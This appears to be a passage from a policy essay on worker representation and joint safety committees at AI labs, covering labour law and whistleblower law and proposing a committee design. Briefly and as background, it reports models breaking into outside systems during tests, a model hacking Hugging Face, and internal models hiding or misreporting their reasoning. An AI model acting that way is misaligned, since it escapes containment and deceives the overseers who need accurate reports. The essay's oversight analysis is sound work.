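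Electing worker representatives also depends on which employees are worried. Fortune quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a lab differs from a sawmill, where the workers nearest the saw have the most to fear and the least authority. Some of the most worried people at a lab would count as managers under Ontario's rules and couldn't stand for a worker seat. The voters would include recruiters and salespeople, who might elect someone less worried than the research director. Marks's impression and what Mills heard could both be accurate, since senior researchers can be more worried than both their junior colleagues and the executives above them.

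### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind employees in London have gone furthest towards a formal role. They started organising in February 2025, the same month that Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. They objected above all to Google's agreements with the Israeli and American militaries. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that one organiser had a wider concern that AI helps authoritarian governments.

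In early May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 per cent to seek union recognition. The CWU and another union, Unite, then wrote to Google to request recognition. Only union members took part in the vote, though headlines described it as a vote to unionise. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize".

According to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), staff want an independent ethics body and a right of "moral refusal" to decline certain projects. The organisers especially have in mind technology that would help an army automate killing or a government spy on people. One employee told WIRED that they would probably also ask Google to end its contract with the Israeli military, be more open about how customers will use its AI, and give some assurance about layoffs due to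 automation.

Moral refusal would share a weakness with Ontario's work refusal, because the company could reassign a researcher's work on a targeting system to a colleague. Refusing would spare the researcher from acting against their conscience, but it would protect the people the system might target only if enough colleagues also refused.

Google turned down the unions' request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters (2026) reported that the two sides had twenty working days for the talks and could extend that period. The meetings left staff feeling that management wasn't taking them seriously. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left the matter to its personnel department as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

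On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require a British employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith throughout. It also argues that a recognised union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which projects staff work on.

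Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while most other accounts of the campaign say about 1,000. The larger figure may be for the whole London office, since the November application reportedly covers only people in product-focused roles. "Somewhat over 1,000" is probably close enough until the two sides or the arbitration committee decide who is in the group. Steinhorn also wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon. The organisers expect a ballot in the coming months, but by that date there was no public sign that the arbitration committee had ordered one or set a date for it.

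The organisers have worked under an unusual restriction, a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that many DeepMind employees had to sign. One employee told the Washington Post that even if Google couldn't enforce it, the purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had been active in the union campaign, published the agreement when she resigned over military contracts that she thought lacked proper human oversight. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change the clause, even for people who have already signed.

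So at least some lab employees are willing to spend most of two years trying to win a say in how their company uses AI. But they mainly want to stop particular customers from using the technology, whereas the labs' safety frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do. Liguori and Coxon both signed the July letter and resigned within months, one over weapons and the other over human extinction.

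### When OpenAI's staff revolted

The best evidence that lab employees would not use these powers for safety is still the 2023 revolt at OpenAI. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return and threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

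The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

The letter doesn't show that employees opposed safety. The board never gave them a safety reason for the dismissal, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who wouldn't explain their decision. Most of today's staff also weren't there at the time. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up about 7 per cent of the people who now list OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn.

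The revolt does show how quickly lab employees can unite when they think their company is about to collapse. If a committee told them a model's release had to be delayed but couldn't say why, perhaps because the test results were secret, they might well side with the chief executive again. Elected representatives would have one advantage over the 2023 board because their colleagues would know them and might trust them without seeing every detail.

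### Shares, selection and loyalty

AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest (become the employee's property) gradually, typically over four years. A researcher who receives shares worth $4 million and leaves after one year would keep $1 million and give up $3 million. Few people could easily give up that much, even if they were worried about safety.

An employee with a seat on a joint committee doesn't have to leave the company to act on a safety concern. If she votes to delay a launch and the delay lowers the share price by 2 per cent, her $4 million in shares loses $80,000 in value. Many people would accept that loss to prevent something they thought was seriously dangerous. Shares can also encourage caution, because a scandal like the Hugging Face hack could cost her more than a delay. But they give her much less reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace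 to the company, or that would happen after she had sold them.

The researcher would worry more about being fired. A factory worker fired for complaining loses her wages until she finds another job, but the researcher would also lose the $3 million in shares. A rule against retaliation that restored her salary but not her shares would leave most of the threat in place.

Stock market listings change this calculation. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possibly record share sales, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public. In the months before a listing, employees have an especially strong reason not to cause trouble. Once they are free to sell some of their shares afterwards, they have less to lose by annoying management. DeepMind's staff are in a different position because they hold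 Alphabet shares, whose price depends much less on any single model.

Someone who thinks nobody should build these models is unlikely to apply to a lab, so the staff will tend to believe that their company is a good one to be building AI, or at least better than its rivals.

Anthropic had the largest share of staff who signed the July letter, but a DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are more "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to their chief executive and his mission, though some are becoming interested in organising. That is a competitor's opinion, but a company that recruits people who care about safety could plausibly also end up with people who trust its leaders to handle it. Anthropic's worker representatives might therefore be the most worried in the industry and still rarely vote against management.

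### What staff want and what a committee would judge

Employees have asked for several things in 2026 that a safety committee couldn't give them, or shouldn't try to.

| What staff have asked for | Who has asked | Could a safety committee judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to slow AI development everywhere | Signatories of the July letter | No, this needs governments, though it could judge whether its own company is ready for the next model |
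| No release of models the company can't control | Some of Mills's sources | Yes, this is the most natural question for it |
| An end to military contracts | DeepMind organisers | Partly. It could judge whether a weapon has enough human oversight, but not whether Google should supply an army |
| A right to refuse projects on ethical grounds | DeepMind organisers | It could support the employee, but the decision is a personal one |
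| Pay, hours, holidays and protection from layoffs | The unions at Google DeepMind, and some staff | No, this is for a union to bargain over |

Unite the Union's website hosts a Google UK petition for bargaining over "Pay, hours & holidays", which is much narrower than what the DeepMind organisers say they want. People may legitimately join a union for better pay, but their votes wouldn't show that they cared about safety risks such as pathogens. A committee that spent its meetings on Google's foreign customers could neglect the test results, while one that refused to discuss military work might lose the support of the staff who had campaigned for the committee. One of the DeepMind employees thought that Americans worry more about extinction than about war departments, so an international company's London and San Francisco offices might elect representatives with quite different priorities.

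### How long the leverage might last

Lab management has to listen to employees it can't replace. Employees Steinhorn interviewed said DeepMind's personnel department worries so much about losing researchers that the company hasn't had layoffs in years. Liguori pointed out that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all need continuous maintenance, so the companies couldn't withstand a strike, though she didn't think one was close.

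But AI increasingly does the work that makes these people valuable. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

At first, automation could make the remaining engineers more powerful. Suppose an AI system can do 80 of the 100 units of work a project needs. An engineer who used to complete one project a year can now complete five, so if she walks out, five projects stop. She keeps this leverage until the AI can do the other 20 units too, after which her absence stops no projects. In this simple model, staff have the most leverage just before they lose it, and they may get little warning.

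A strike at one lab also wouldn't stop its rivals, just as Google's withdrawal didn't stop Project Maven. But a company can manage a short pause. Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face hack. Management made that decision itself, after a widely alarming incident.

Automation could also undermine the assumption that workers see hazards first. If AI systems come to run most experiments and read most results, researchers may see little more than their managers do. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it, so even a diligent researcher might miss the warning signs.

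This suggests that staff who want a formal role should ask for one now, as Lovely argued in May. Union recognition may be too slow to rely on alone. The DeepMind campaign took 21 months to get from Alphabet's policy change to the November application, and it still had no date for a ballot. A written agreement with management could come sooner, perhaps when the company badly wants to keep its researchers. The agreement should be hard to cancel, because management will have less reason to honour it once the company needs fewer researchers.

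### What elected representatives would probably do

Elected representatives would probably be most useful on practical problems that few colleagues would oppose fixing. Models from three companies have broken into outside systems during tests, so worker representatives would very likely press for better-sealed test environments. They would also probably support a delay of a few days or weeks if testers they knew said the tests weren't finished. Each employee would lose little from such a short delay, and some managers might welcome having somebody else ask for it.

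Employees would be much less likely to vote to halt training while competitors continued. Many of the most worried employees say only a coordinated slowdown would work, and the less worried ones own shares and have a product to think about. Employees would probably split on military contracts.

The employees who stand for election and vote might be more cautious than average, since those who care most about safety have the most reason to take part. Suppose 500 people in a company of 5,000 care strongly about safety and all of them vote, but overall turnout is only 30 per cent. They would be a tenth of the staff but a third of the 1,500 voters. This could produce diligent representatives, but management could say, with some justification, that those representatives didn't speak for the workforce.

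All of this is guesswork, because no lab seems to have published a staff survey that would settle it. An independent pollster could ask every employee, in confidence, whether the company should delay a launch if its testers want six more weeks, a rival will probably launch in three, and waiting is likely to lower the share price by 2 per cent. Randomly varying the length of the delay and the fall in the share price between employees would show how quickly support for waiting drops as each increases. The pollster should also record each person's job, seniority and unvested shares, and put the same question to managers. If managers and other employees gave nearly identical answers, elected seats would add little to the decision, though representatives might still hear about problems that nobody would take to a manager.

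A union ballot at DeepMind would be less informative, because employees could vote for the union to oppose weapons work, protect their jobs or get longer holidays. If a lab set up a joint committee, its minutes would eventually be better evidence than any survey, because they would record how often worker representatives asked for a delay that the managers on the committee opposed. Later tests might show who had been right.

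## What the law allows and requires at an AI lab

An American AI lab that set up a joint committee like Ontario's could break federal labour law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bans company-run unions, and the ban also covers some ordinary safety committees. Britain has no such ban, and a recognised union there can require an employer to set up a safety committee, though only for hazards to staff. Neither country gives employees a legal say in whether a model is safe to release.

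### The American ban on company unions

In the 1930s, many American employers set up staff committees that they controlled to keep independent unions out. A manager at Greyhound, the bus company, wrote that the firm should pick committee members who would serve its interests and who "will not be radical". Congress responded to such committees with section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids an employer to dominate, interfere with or fund a "labor organization".

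In U.S. law, a labor organization is any body, union or not, in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. In 1959, in a case about employee committees at the Cabot Carbon company, the Supreme Court ruled that "dealing with" an employer includes discussions that fall well short of negotiating a contract.

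*Electromation, Inc* (1992), a decision by the National Labor Relations Board (the labour board, the federal agency that applies the Act), shows how an employer can break this rule without trying to. Electromation made electrical components and had about 200 employees and no union. In late 1988 it was losing money, so it cut an attendance bonus and replaced the next year's raises with one-off payments. After 68 employees signed a petition, the company's president set up "action committees" of employees and managers on subjects such as absenteeism and pay. One committee proposed a new attendance bonus. The company's controller, who sat on the committee, rejected it as too expensive, and the employees proposed a cheaper version. Then the Teamsters union demanded recognition, and the company withdrew from the committees.

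The board decided that the committees were a labor organization because employees had made proposals about pay and attendance and management had considered them. It also decided that the company had dominated the committees, because the company had thought them up, chosen their subjects and set their size. The company hadn't known about the union's campaign at the time, but the board ruled that an employer can break the law without being hostile to unions. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1994.

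In 1993 the board applied the same test to a unionised du Pont plant. Devaney (1994), one of the board members who decided the case, describes it in *Electromation and Du Pont*. The union had proposed a joint safety committee, but du Pont refused and set up its own committees. These included managers and decided by consensus, so the managers could block any proposal before it reached their superiors. The board found six safety committees and a fitness committee unlawful. But it allowed du Pont's safety conferences, where employees shared experiences and suggested ideas in small groups. The company had told them that only the union could handle bargaining issues, and the board accepted this as a good-faith effort even though some of those issues may have come up anyway.

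In *EFCO Corporation v. NLRB* (2000), the Fourth Circuit agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that three of a manufacturer's four employee committees, including the one on safety, were unlawful. The company had created the committees to make itself more efficient.

A non-union lab that copied Ontario's rules would risk the same result. The employer's duty to reply in writing is the best part of Ontario's model, but it comes close to the board's definition of dealing with an employer, because staff make a proposal and management has to consider it. The lab could argue that it didn't dominate the committee, but this would be hard if it had written the committee's rules and appointed half its members.

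A state can't easily solve the problem by making committees compulsory. Devaney reports that in 1993 the board's lawyers recommended a complaint against an employer for forming a safety committee that Tennessee law required, because they thought federal law overrode the state's. This was legal advice, not a court ruling, and Oregon has kept its own requirement since 1991. Still, a Californian law that copied Ontario's section 9 for AI labs would invite the same challenge. EHS Today's *Do's, Don'ts of Employee Safety Committees* reports that employer groups raised a similar objection when the federal safety agency drafted a rule requiring employees to take part in safety programmes.

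The board rules on few committees. Devaney cites a 1993 survey in which 56 per cent of non-union workplaces had a safety committee, yet a year later he counted only six cases before the board about employee committees of any kind. The board can act only after somebody files a charge, and its usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, not a fine. The risk is probably highest when a union is recruiting, because the union then has a reason to file one. A lab whose staff are starting to organise should therefore be more careful than these figures suggest.

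### Committees that American law permits

A lab could avoid the ban in several ways, but each has a drawback.

| Design | Why it should be lawful | Drawback at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| A union bargains for the committee | Staff chose the union, which agrees the committee's rules | Staff have to win a union first |
| Staff create and run the committee | Management didn't form it or write its rules | Management can ignore it |
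| Staff only share ideas | Nobody makes proposals for management to accept or reject | Nobody has to answer |
| The committee makes decisions itself | It does a manager's job instead of dealing with managers | Members may lose legal protection |
| The committee discusses only outsider harm | It arguably doesn't deal with working conditions | It can't discuss retaliation or workload |

Unions have often bargained for joint safety committees. *Labor-management Safety and Health Committee Provisions* found clauses on local joint committees in 219 (29 per cent) of 744 large private-sector contracts that expired between 1997 and 2007.

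Courts have also been fairly lenient when employees proposed a committee themselves. In a 1955 case involving Chicago Rawhide, employees had asked for the first meeting, met without managers present and chosen their own members. The court treated the company's help as lawful cooperation. Researchers at a lab could similarly elect a committee and ask management to meet with it. The Act lets an employer meet with employees during working hours without docking their pay.

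The fourth design comes from the National Labor Relations Board's *Crown Cork & Seal Co*, a 2001 decision about a can factory. The factory's safety committee had about a dozen members, including some managers and two members from each of the four production teams. A team of fifteen managers reviewed many of the committee's decisions, and the plant manager could overrule any of them. The board's prosecutor argued that a committee without the final say must be dealing with management. The board disagreed because the company had given the committee a manager's authority, and senior managers also review junior managers' decisions. In an earlier case, the board had ruled against a grievance committee at another company, Keeler Brass. That committee went back and forth with management until both sides agreed.

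Under *Crown Cork*, a committee that can pause a launch, even if the chief executive can reverse the pause, may be on safer legal ground than one that can only recommend a pause. To follow that decision, an AI lab would have to give its committee more power than Ontario gives most of its safety committees.

### Who loses protection

The Act protects employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other people. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, who make company policy and put it into effect. In 1980 it ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted.

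A research lead who assigns experiments to four engineers might well count as a supervisor. Elected members of a committee with real authority over launches might count as managers, for much the same reason as the professors. The lab could then fire them for organising their colleagues without breaking the Act, although whistleblower law might still protect some of what they said. If senior researchers are the most worried people at the labs, as Marks told Fortune, labour law gives the least protection to the employees who are most worried.

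### Is danger to the public a working condition?

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over working conditions, including hazards to staff, but not over decisions at the core of the business. In First National Maintenance (1981), a cleaning contractor dropped a nursing home as a client after a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of that decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself.

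A lab would presumably argue that releasing a model or selling it to an army is the same kind of decision. The union could still bargain over the effects on staff. If an early launch required testers to work every weekend for two months, the union could demand extra testers or a limit on hours, and either might improve the tests.

The board has been reluctant to treat danger to outsiders as a working condition. In a 2004 case, two employees of a nursing home in New York State had called a government hotline about excessive heat. The board ruled that the Act didn't protect the call because they were concerned about the residents, not their own working conditions. On that reasoning, testers who say "this model could help someone make a pathogen" have less protection than testers who say "we're too exhausted to test this model properly". Staff can often truthfully say both, and would be wise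 to.

Whether public danger is a working condition also affects whether a lab can set up a committee to discuss it. If it is, a union can demand bargaining over it, but the lab's committee may be unlawful. If it isn't, the union can't insist on bargaining, but the lab is free to set up the committee. Devaney sees a strong argument that a committee avoids section 8(a)(2) if it discusses only subjects on which employers needn't bargain. No ruling seems to have tested this at an AI lab, but given the nursing home case, a lab could probably set up an elected committee on model risk without breaking the Act.

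The committee would have to avoid discussing retaliation, workload and any right to refuse projects, which are much more clearly working conditions. That is a serious limit, because fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons committees fail. The lab could deal with retaliation in a separate policy, or a union could bargain over it.

### The labour board's present position

The board now has a 3–1 Republican majority, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Roadmap for Reversing Biden-Era Labor Decisions* (2026). In August 2026 the board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, told regional offices that the board should revisit thirteen Biden-era decisions (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*). Jackson Lewis, another law firm, says the general counsel has already challenged seven and is waiting for suitable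 cases on the other six. *Electromation* isn't among the thirteen, since it dates from 1992. Regional offices apply existing law for now.

Two of Carey's targets matter to lab staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) reports that one is Miller Plastic, a 2023 decision that made it easier for a single worker's complaint, in that case about his employer's COVID-19 precautions, to count as protected group action. Reed Smith's *What to expect from NLRB General Counsel Carey* identifies the other as the rule against broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. Reversing that rule would make it easier for labs to pay departing employees to stay silent, as Ferreras fears.

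In September, the NLRB's new majority ended a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

Enforcement is also weak. *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) reported that the board was short of staff and making it harder for workers to submit complaints. In a September letter, Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee objected that Carey's office had offered Amazon a settlement in a long-running case although the drivers' union opposed it. A lab researcher fired for organising a safety protest might have a good case and still wait a long time for a result.

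### Britain's three subjects

When Britain's Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's reported position that a union would have no say over projects is therefore right about what the law can force the company to discuss.

The organisers Steinhorn interviewed pointed mainly to their leverage, but they also have a legal argument. The statute lets the two sides agree to bargain over more than the three subjects, and its general definition of collective bargaining includes how an employer allocates work. An agreement letting researchers decline a project would fit that definition fairly well. The company would have to consent, though, and the union's main way to pressure it would be to strike.

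British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a dispute about employment, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In 1982 a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new contract term. DeepMind's organisers would therefore have a stronger claim to protection if they struck for a right of moral refusal, which concerns their own daily work, than if they struck to end Google's contract with the Israeli military.

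The arbitration committee may also have to decide which staff a union would represent. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes such a dispute over the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff, in which the two sides disagreed about the representation of managers. The committee expected to decide by 20 November. British law has no general exclusion for managers, so a union at DeepMind could represent some senior researchers whom American law would exclude.

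Even narrow recognition would let the union require a safety committee. Under regulations from 1977, a recognised union can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and see safety documents. If two of them ask in writing, the employer must set up a committee within three months. But under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the committee's job is to review measures that protect employees, so DeepMind could refuse to discuss pathogens with it.

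The same Act requires employers to protect outsiders from risks to their health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. It also lets ministers give safety committees further functions by regulation. A British government could therefore probably extend these committees' role to cover harm to outsiders without a new Act.

Unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit since 30 October 2026, and employers that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Three days after the right took effect, Google agreed to let the union Prospect meet its more than 7,000 British staff in its offices and online (Stan, 2026; see also Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). This deal is separate from the CWU and Unite's application at DeepMind. Prospect hopes to recruit enough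 members to seek recognition, partly to influence how Google introduces AI, but the access right doesn't oblige Google to bargain.

Staff without a union can also require a British company with at least 50 employees to negotiate arrangements for informing and consulting them. This takes 2 per cent of employees, or 15 people if that is more, so a company with 7,000 employees would need 140. The employer wouldn't have to follow the staff's advice, and it could withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business.

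### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, even without a union. On some subjects, including internal rules on health protection and the introduction of technology that can monitor staff, the employer can't act without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation panel. At a lab's German office, the council could delay software that logged what researchers typed, but not the release of a model. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also keep a committee of staff informed about production and investment plans. That committee might hear about a launch in advance, but management would still decide whether to go ahead.

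### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws deal more directly with harm to people outside the lab. The most specific is California's SB 53, which Kodama and Chen (2026) explain for lab staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

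SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California whose job includes assessing or managing risk. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, they can report it even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

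Another section of California's labour code protects all employees in the state, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's data centre sees results suggesting that a model could help someone make a pathogen. If the company has ignored its published safety framework, it has violated SB 53, and the engineer is protected in reporting it. If the company has followed a framework that is too weak, neither provision clearly protects the engineer, because managing risk isn't part of the engineer's job.

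Large developers must also give their risk staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. This is useful, but anonymity offers little protection if only five people have seen the test result being reported.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised not to retaliate against people who give regulators information about systemic risks. They also promised to let staff challenge risk decisions internally, and a joint committee would be one way to do this. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, though most researchers in San Francisco and London don't have such contracts. The directive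 requires employers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

British law protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. This covers dangers to the public as well as staff, and the worker doesn't have to be a risk specialist. The law also overrides any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, so DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause couldn't lawfully stop one.

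The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

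### What a right to report leaves out

Suppose a tester at a large Californian lab finds on Monday that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards, and the model is due to launch on Thursday. She reports it through the lab's anonymous channel that evening. SB 53 protects her from retaliation. But the company doesn't owe her an update for a month, and by then millions of people may have been using the model for nearly four weeks.

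She could also call the attorney general, but that wouldn't stop the launch. If the company had broken its own framework, it might later have to pay a fine of up to $1 million per violation. By contrast, when a Swedish safety representative stops a job, it stays stopped until an inspector rules on it.

The tester also knows about the problem only because she ran the test. SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but it doesn't give employees a right to see test results, so a colleague who suspected the same weakness couldn't demand the data. The company has to tell the tester what it did about her report, but it doesn't have to explain to anyone else on the staff why it went ahead.

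A lab could fill some of these gaps by writing a committee on model risk into its published safety framework, because SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding. If the framework promised the committee a written answer before every launch and management skipped one, the state could fine the company, and any employee in California could report the breach with legal protection. The company could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change. For a company of that size, explaining the change publicly would probably matter more than a $1 million fine.

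## What a joint committee at an AI lab could look like

Suppose an AI lab with 5,000 employees sets up a joint committee on model risk. No AI lab seems to have tried anything similar, so the committee's size, deadlines and powers are illustrative.

The labs' own rules leave room for a joint committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies said only that they "may consider", or similar, major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best framework on each criterion would have scored 75 per cent. The scores measure what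 companies promised rather than what they did, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

### What the committee would cover

The committee would review releases, the internal use of unreleased models, large training runs and security.

Releases are the easiest to review because each has a date, a set of test results and a decision-maker. But a committee limited to releases would have had no say over the model that hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its disclosure, quoted by Fortune, that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved". Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had, and a committee that covered internal use could have demanded a written answer.

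A lab may use dozens of models internally, and hundreds of engineers may depend on one of them. The committee could therefore limit its reviews to models that the lab is letting run unsupervised or reach the internet for the first time.

The committee could review training runs that exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and the lab could raise the threshold if runs of that size become routine. The lab has no test results before a run begins, so the committee would examine the plan, including when the lab will pause training to test the model. Security is the most awkward subject because a thief could use a list of the lab's weak points. Two representatives could read the details and summarize them for the others.

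The committee would leave pay and military customers to a union or to management.

### Who would sit on it

The committee would have five managers and five worker representatives. Staff would elect the worker representatives by secret ballot for two-year terms. At least one manager would need the authority to delay a launch.

The teams that test models and protect the lab's systems would elect two of the five representatives, and everyone else would elect three. Two seats are reserved because the committee might otherwise have nobody who can read a test log. The drawback is that a team of thirty people would choose a representative while the manager they all work for watches. Anyone who doesn't take part in release decisions could stand for election, including senior researchers, though American labour law may not protect all of them.

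Each representative would get one day a week for committee work, so together they would take up one full-time job. If an average employee costs the lab $1 million a year, their committee time would cost $1 million a year too. A single full-time representative would cost the same but would soon lose touch with the research. Part-time representatives risk falling behind their colleagues, so someone outside the teams that launch models should write their performance reviews.

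Representatives also need protection from dismissal. Kodama and Chen note that the promise against retaliation in the EU's code of practice covers dismissal, bad performance reviews and legal action, but only for people who report risks to the authorities. The lab would have to extend this promise to committee work. If it dismissed a representative, an outside arbitrator would rule within 30 days, and the representative's shares would keep vesting until the ruling. For someone with $1 million in shares vesting each year, 30 days of vesting would cost the lab about $82,000, even if the representative turned out to have leaked secrets.

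OpenAI's dismissals in October show why an outsider should decide such cases. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company said the three employees had broken the "deep level of trust" that safe systems need. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings expose the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral. But an arbitrator would be useful even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues would have more reason to believe the company.

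### What it could see, and when management must reply

Representatives would receive test results at the same time as executives, along with the original test plan. They would need the plan to see whether the test was completed, because a partial test can produce the same clean result as a full one. They wouldn't need access to the models. Kodama and Chen list what the EU's code recommends for evaluators, including enough computing power, versions of the model with few safeguards where appropriate, and at least twenty working days before a release. The committee could check whether the lab's evaluators got these.

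The simplest rule for incidents would be to send the committee a copy of every report that the lab sends to a regulator. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. But these reports leave out many near misses, so the committee would also need the lab's internal log. For example, California's definition of an incident excludes cases where a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception.

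Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The committee could therefore have the right to order new tests, using up to 1 per cent of the lab's computing budget for evaluations. Members would probably use some of that to test their pet theories, which is why the share is small.

Ontario's twenty-one-day deadline for answering a committee's recommendations is too long for a lab that releases a model every month. Management would have two working days to answer a recommendation about a scheduled release and ten for anything else. If management missed the deadline for a release, the launch would wait until it replied. Short deadlines may lead to superficial replies, so management would have to name the evidence it relied on.

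### Three levels of power

An advisory committee would have only the powers described so far. It could see the evidence, make recommendations and get written answers.

In the notice-issuing version, a trained representative could also order management to fix a breach of the lab's published framework by a set date. As in Australia, management could ask an outsider to review the notice, and the request would suspend the notice until the outsider ruled. In the strongest version, any three of the five worker representatives could pause a release, an internal deployment or a training run for up to ten days. They would have to show reasonable grounds to fear serious harm, but not that the lab had broken a rule.

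Both stronger versions need an outside body to settle disputes, and no American regulator does this for AI models. For now, the lab could use a panel of three experts who don't work for it or own its shares. At Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint them, and at OpenAI the board's safety committee could. The lab would pay them a fixed fee in advance, so that no single ruling affected their income. The panel would still be weaker than a public inspectorate, because a lab that disliked its rulings could abolish it.

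A pause would end after ten days unless the panel confirmed it. Work stoppages in Sweden have no expiry date, but a public inspector soon rules on them. With a private panel, an open-ended pause could leave a lab stuck because three experts couldn't agree. But management would gain from delay if pauses expired, so the panel would have to hear the case even if management didn't turn up. After three mistaken pauses in a year, any further pause would also need one manager's vote.

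### One release under each version

The lab plans to launch a model on Friday. Its evaluators have been testing whether the model can break out of a sealed network, and they planned 100 attempts over twenty working days. On Monday, two evaluators notice that the test stopped after twelve days and 60 attempts because somebody had moved the computing power to launch preparations. The model hadn't escaped in any of the 60 attempts. With twice the computing power, the remaining 40 would take four working days.

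| Day | Advisory | Notice-issuing | Able to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The evaluators tell a representative, who compares the plan with the log | Same | Same |
| Tuesday | The committee splits, and the worker co-chair recommends finishing the test | A representative asks the research director to finish the test, and the director refuses | Same request, same refusal |
| Wednesday | Management considers its reply | The representative issues a notice, and management asks the panel to review it | Three representatives pause the launch, and management calls the panel |
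| Thursday | The chief executive writes that 60 clean attempts are enough | The panel starts reading the file | The lab restarts the test to end the pause sooner |
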